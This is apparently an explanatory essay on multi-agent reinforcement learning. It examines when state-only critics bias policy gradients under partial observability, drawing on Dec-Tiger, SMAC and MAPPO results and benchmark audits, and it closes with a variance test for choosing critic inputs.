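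Lyu and colleagues conclude that a state critic is unbiased for reactive policies only if observations are deterministic. This condition is stricter than necessary for a critic that learns Q^π(s, a). Once the joint action is given, the sound that led to it no longer matters, because the next choice depends on a new sound. V(s) has no action as input, so it must average over the sounds.

This averaging can bias the gradient when a program uses V(s′) in place of future rewards and the action affects the quality of the next observation. In Dec-Tiger, the sound agents hear after a door opens is meaningless. If both agents open the same door first and then act on what they hear, the last step is worth −57.5. But V(s′) is still about −12.18, because the team almost always listens first. The critic overvalues opening the door by about 45.3 points.

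Approximate agreement can be enough. Suppose that, for any state and joint action, the values of the histories leading to that state differ by at most ε. The state value is an average of these values, so it is within ε of each of them. Its average over the joint belief is then within ε of the history value, so the state critic can reverse the ranking of two joint actions only if their history values differ by less than 2ε. For the second listen of three-step Dec-Tiger, ε is about 45, because the values range from −30.33 to 14.70 with the tiger in the same place.

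### Three tasks where the critics perform alike

In their 2022 experiments, Lyu and colleagues found little difference between state, history and history-state critics on three small tasks.

In Meeting-in-a-Grid, two agents try to meet on a grid where each sees its own location but not its partner's. The best plan is to go to an agreed spot, such as the centre, and wait. In Find Treasure, one agent stands on a trigger that opens a door while the other goes through to the treasure. Remembering earlier observations doesn't help an agent in either task, so histories that lead to the same state have similar returns.

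The agents in Recycling collect small and large items and see only their own battery levels. A large item needs both agents at once, so each would have to estimate its partner's battery level from past observations. With every critic, the agents settled on a reactive policy of collecting only small items, for which a state critic has little bias. The similar scores therefore do not show that a state critic would be harmless for a team that had learned to cooperate.

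### StarCraft and the input to the critic

State critics did better in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with each type of critic on five SMAC maps, and the state critic performed best overall on most of them.

They attribute this to how SMAC generates observations. An agent's observation is a copy of the state with distant units masked out. Those units rarely affect what the agent should do, so hiding them has little effect on returns. The state is also compact, whereas a history contains outdated and repeated information that a network must learn to ignore.

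Yu and colleagues had compared several critic inputs on SMAC a year earlier. They used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change a policy.

| Critic input | Result on SMAC |
|---|---|
| All agents' current observations | Ineffective, especially with many agents |
| The state supplied by the game | Better, but weak on harder maps |
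| That state and the agent's own observation | Strong |
| The same, without duplicate features | Strong, and better still on a few maps |

The game's state omits details such as which agent the critic is evaluating, which actions that agent can take and how far it is from other units. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic both global and local features.

So MAPPO's success is not good evidence for critics that receive only the state. The critic in recurrent MAPPO also has its own memory, so if its input includes the agent's observation at every step, it can build up a record of what that agent has seen. This makes it more like a history-state critic.

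A central critic was not always necessary either. PPO with individual critics performed nearly as well as MAPPO on most of the 23 maps. On the map with 27 agents, however, it won 69.5% of battles, compared with 93.8% for the better version of MAPPO. The two methods also scored about equally in two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and PPO with individual critics averaged 20.75. In Hanabi, MAPPO's critic received both the player's observation and the player's own cards, which the player cannot see.

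PPO programs also reduce the bias through the way they calculate advantages. Yu and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which combines the one-step advantages δ from the present step and later ones:

A = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, this is just the one-step advantage. With λ = 1, the program uses the actual rewards, and V(s) is a harmless baseline. The following table applies this formula to the third step of four-step Dec-Tiger, for an agent that has heard "left" twice and a critic that receives the state and the time step:

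| λ | Advantage of listening | Advantage of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7.68 |
| 0.95 | 2.07 | −20.05 |
| 1 | 2.18 | −21.51 |

The ranking is correct for any λ above about 0.25, so the common setting λ = 0.95 largely removes the state critic's worst error on this problem. Lyu and colleagues used one-step advantages in their Dec-Tiger experiments, where the error has its full effect. Ignoring discounting, the actual reward received d steps later has a weight of only λᵈ, and V(s′) makes up the rest. With λ = 0.95, this weight falls below one half at 14 steps, so the bias can return if information pays off only much later.

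### What the benchmarks demand

Later work raised doubts about what results on SMAC can show. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that observed only their own identity and the time step, so they could not react to anything in the battle. With MAPPO, these agents still did as well as agents with normal observations on bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z. Lyu and colleagues had compared critics on all of these maps except 3s5z.

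If a team can win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, its later choices need not depend on what it has observed. A critic given the state and the time step would then be exact, so tests on these maps cannot show the harm a state critic does when observations matter. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's team values with every feature hidden except the time step. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%.

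On four other SMAC maps, neither MAPPO nor QMIX learned a good policy from the time step alone. Ellis and colleagues randomised unit types and starting positions in SMACv2 to remove this shortcut, and agents without observations then failed on every map. But MAPPO and PPO with individual critics performed almost identically, so the central state still seemed to contribute little.

Randomness alone does not make agents depend on each other's information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" when one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice but that the other agent cannot infer. They added a harder version of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. In the strictest setting, where that agent's teammates never see the enemy, agents struggled to reach even modest win rates. When all agents could see the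 enemies within range, they came close to solving some of the same maps.

Two more recent studies examine other benchmarks. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues rewarded four agents for predicting each other's actions. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97, but agents with neither scored 9.23 because they had settled on predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two agents with unfamiliar partners, both groups scored below 5.

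The same group's larger audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), covers 37 scenarios. The researchers trained agents with and without memory ten times each, using PPO with both individual and central critics. They counted memory as useful if it significantly raised the return and the agents' actions depended on their histories. They also tested whether one agent's private information helped predict another's action.

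| Benchmark | Memory improves returns | A teammate's information predicts actions |
|---|---|---|
| Particle simulations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax, robots with jointly controlled bodies | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
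| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 |

Memory improved returns in only 43% of the scenarios. The result for the original SMAX maps may seem to conflict with the success of fixed action sequences on SMAC, but the difference may arise because Ellis and colleagues gave their agents the time step in these tests. An agent without it may need memory just to count steps.

The audit measures what current methods learn, not what the best policy would need. Agents in Recycling would also seem not to benefit from memory if judged only by their learned policies. The audit also does not compare state critics with history critics. Even where memory brought no benefit, the agents' actions still depended somewhat on their histories, so a state critic could have been slightly biased there too.

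Single-agent benchmarks have started to address this problem. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) selects tasks where handling hidden information better has been shown to raise performance. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) pairs each partially observable task with a fully observable version, because a high return alone does not show that memory caused it.

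*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) tests state critics more directly. A drone with a camera learns to catch another drone, which follows one of four fixed behaviours. In an open arena, a critic with only the state did as well as one that also received the actor's memory. In an arena with a wall that could hide the target, the critic with memory did slightly better. This fits the theory, because the wall means the pursuer can remember different last sightings of the target even when both drones are in the same positions. The experiments used λ = 0.95, which may have kept the difference small.

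The same experiments also show how much ease of learning matters. A critic with the state and a separate memory is unbiased in theory, but in the open arena it did worse than the state critic. A critic with the state, the current observation and the previous action failed in both arenas. Louette and colleagues attribute this failure to its lack of memory, but the state critic had no memory either and received less information. Some difficulty in training must therefore have contributed.

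### Is Dec-Tiger too contrived?

Dec-Tiger has only two states, and few real tasks penalise a wrong choice so severely. A sceptic could argue that the puzzle is contrived to make state values fail. Changing one feature at a time shows which features cause the failure.

Noisy private signals give teams in the same state different knowledge. If hearing were perfect, all teams that had listened once would know where the tiger was. A state critic with the time step would then be exact for a team that listened and then opened the treasure door. Differences in knowledge can also have other sources. In Baisero and Amato's maze, they depend on whether the agent has already seen the beacon.

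The agents' actions also determine what they will know later. Listening has a penalty and produces only information, while opening a door makes earlier information useless. Suppose instead that the tiger never moved and the agents heard it at every step, whatever they did. The state critic would still give the same value to teams that had heard different things, but its error would be the same for every action and so would not affect the agents' choices.

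Penalties for poor coordination mainly increase the damage from a state critic's mistake. The single-agent tiger problem has no such penalties. At the third of four steps, an agent that has heard "left" twice can expect 5.68 in total if it opens the right-hand door and 6.62 if it listens again. With one-step advantages, a state critic values opening 7.68 points above listening, exactly as in the team version. Opening the door loses only 0.94 points here, compared with 23.70 for the team, whose other member does not know that the tiger has moved.

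The failure can occur outside Dec-Tiger, whenever agents in the same state may know different things and can act to change what they know. The driver who looks over one shoulder and the search drone that climbs are both in this position. Coordination penalties are also common. For example, two robots may drop a load if they pull in different directions. The state critic also did worse than the history-state critic in Box Pushing and Cleaner. Lyu and colleagues advise against state-only critics wherever agents must actively gather information.

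Other realistic tasks lack these features. The drones carrying a shared load may be one example, since the researchers suggest the load's position reveals enough about the other drones even without past observations.

### A test for designers

A designer with a simulator can check whether histories that share a state have different returns:

1. Run the team many times, and save the state, the time step and every agent's memory along the way.
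2. Group the records that have the same state and time step.
3. Draw two records at random from a group. Restart the simulator from each, make the agents take the same joint action, and let them continue with their own policies. Record the squared difference between the two returns, and average it over many such pairs to get D₁.
4. Do the same with pairs of runs that both start from the same record, to get D₂.

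Chance events after the restart contribute equally to both averages, so

(D₁ − D₂)/2 = Var(Q^π(θ, s, a) | s),

which measures how much the histories' values vary within one state. For the second listen of three-step Dec-Tiger, the variance is about 155. This is a standard deviation of 12.4 around a state value of 7.19, so the designer should give the critic the agents' histories.

If the variance is close to zero for all the joint actions the agents might take, a state critic is adequate for that team. If it is large, the designer should check whether the history changes the differences between actions, since an error that is the same for every action does no harm. In large problems, where exact states rarely recur, the designer can train one network to predict returns from the state, time step and joint action, and another that also receives the agents' memories. If the second network predicts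 returns in new episodes clearly better, the expected return depends on the histories as well as the state.

The result applies only to the policy tested. A Dec-Tiger team that always opens the left door would pass, because its actions never depend on what it has heard. The designer should therefore also test a team that gathers information, whether trained with a history-state critic or programmed by hand. In Dec-Tiger, a simple rule such as listening twice and opening a door after two matching sounds is enough to reveal the problem.
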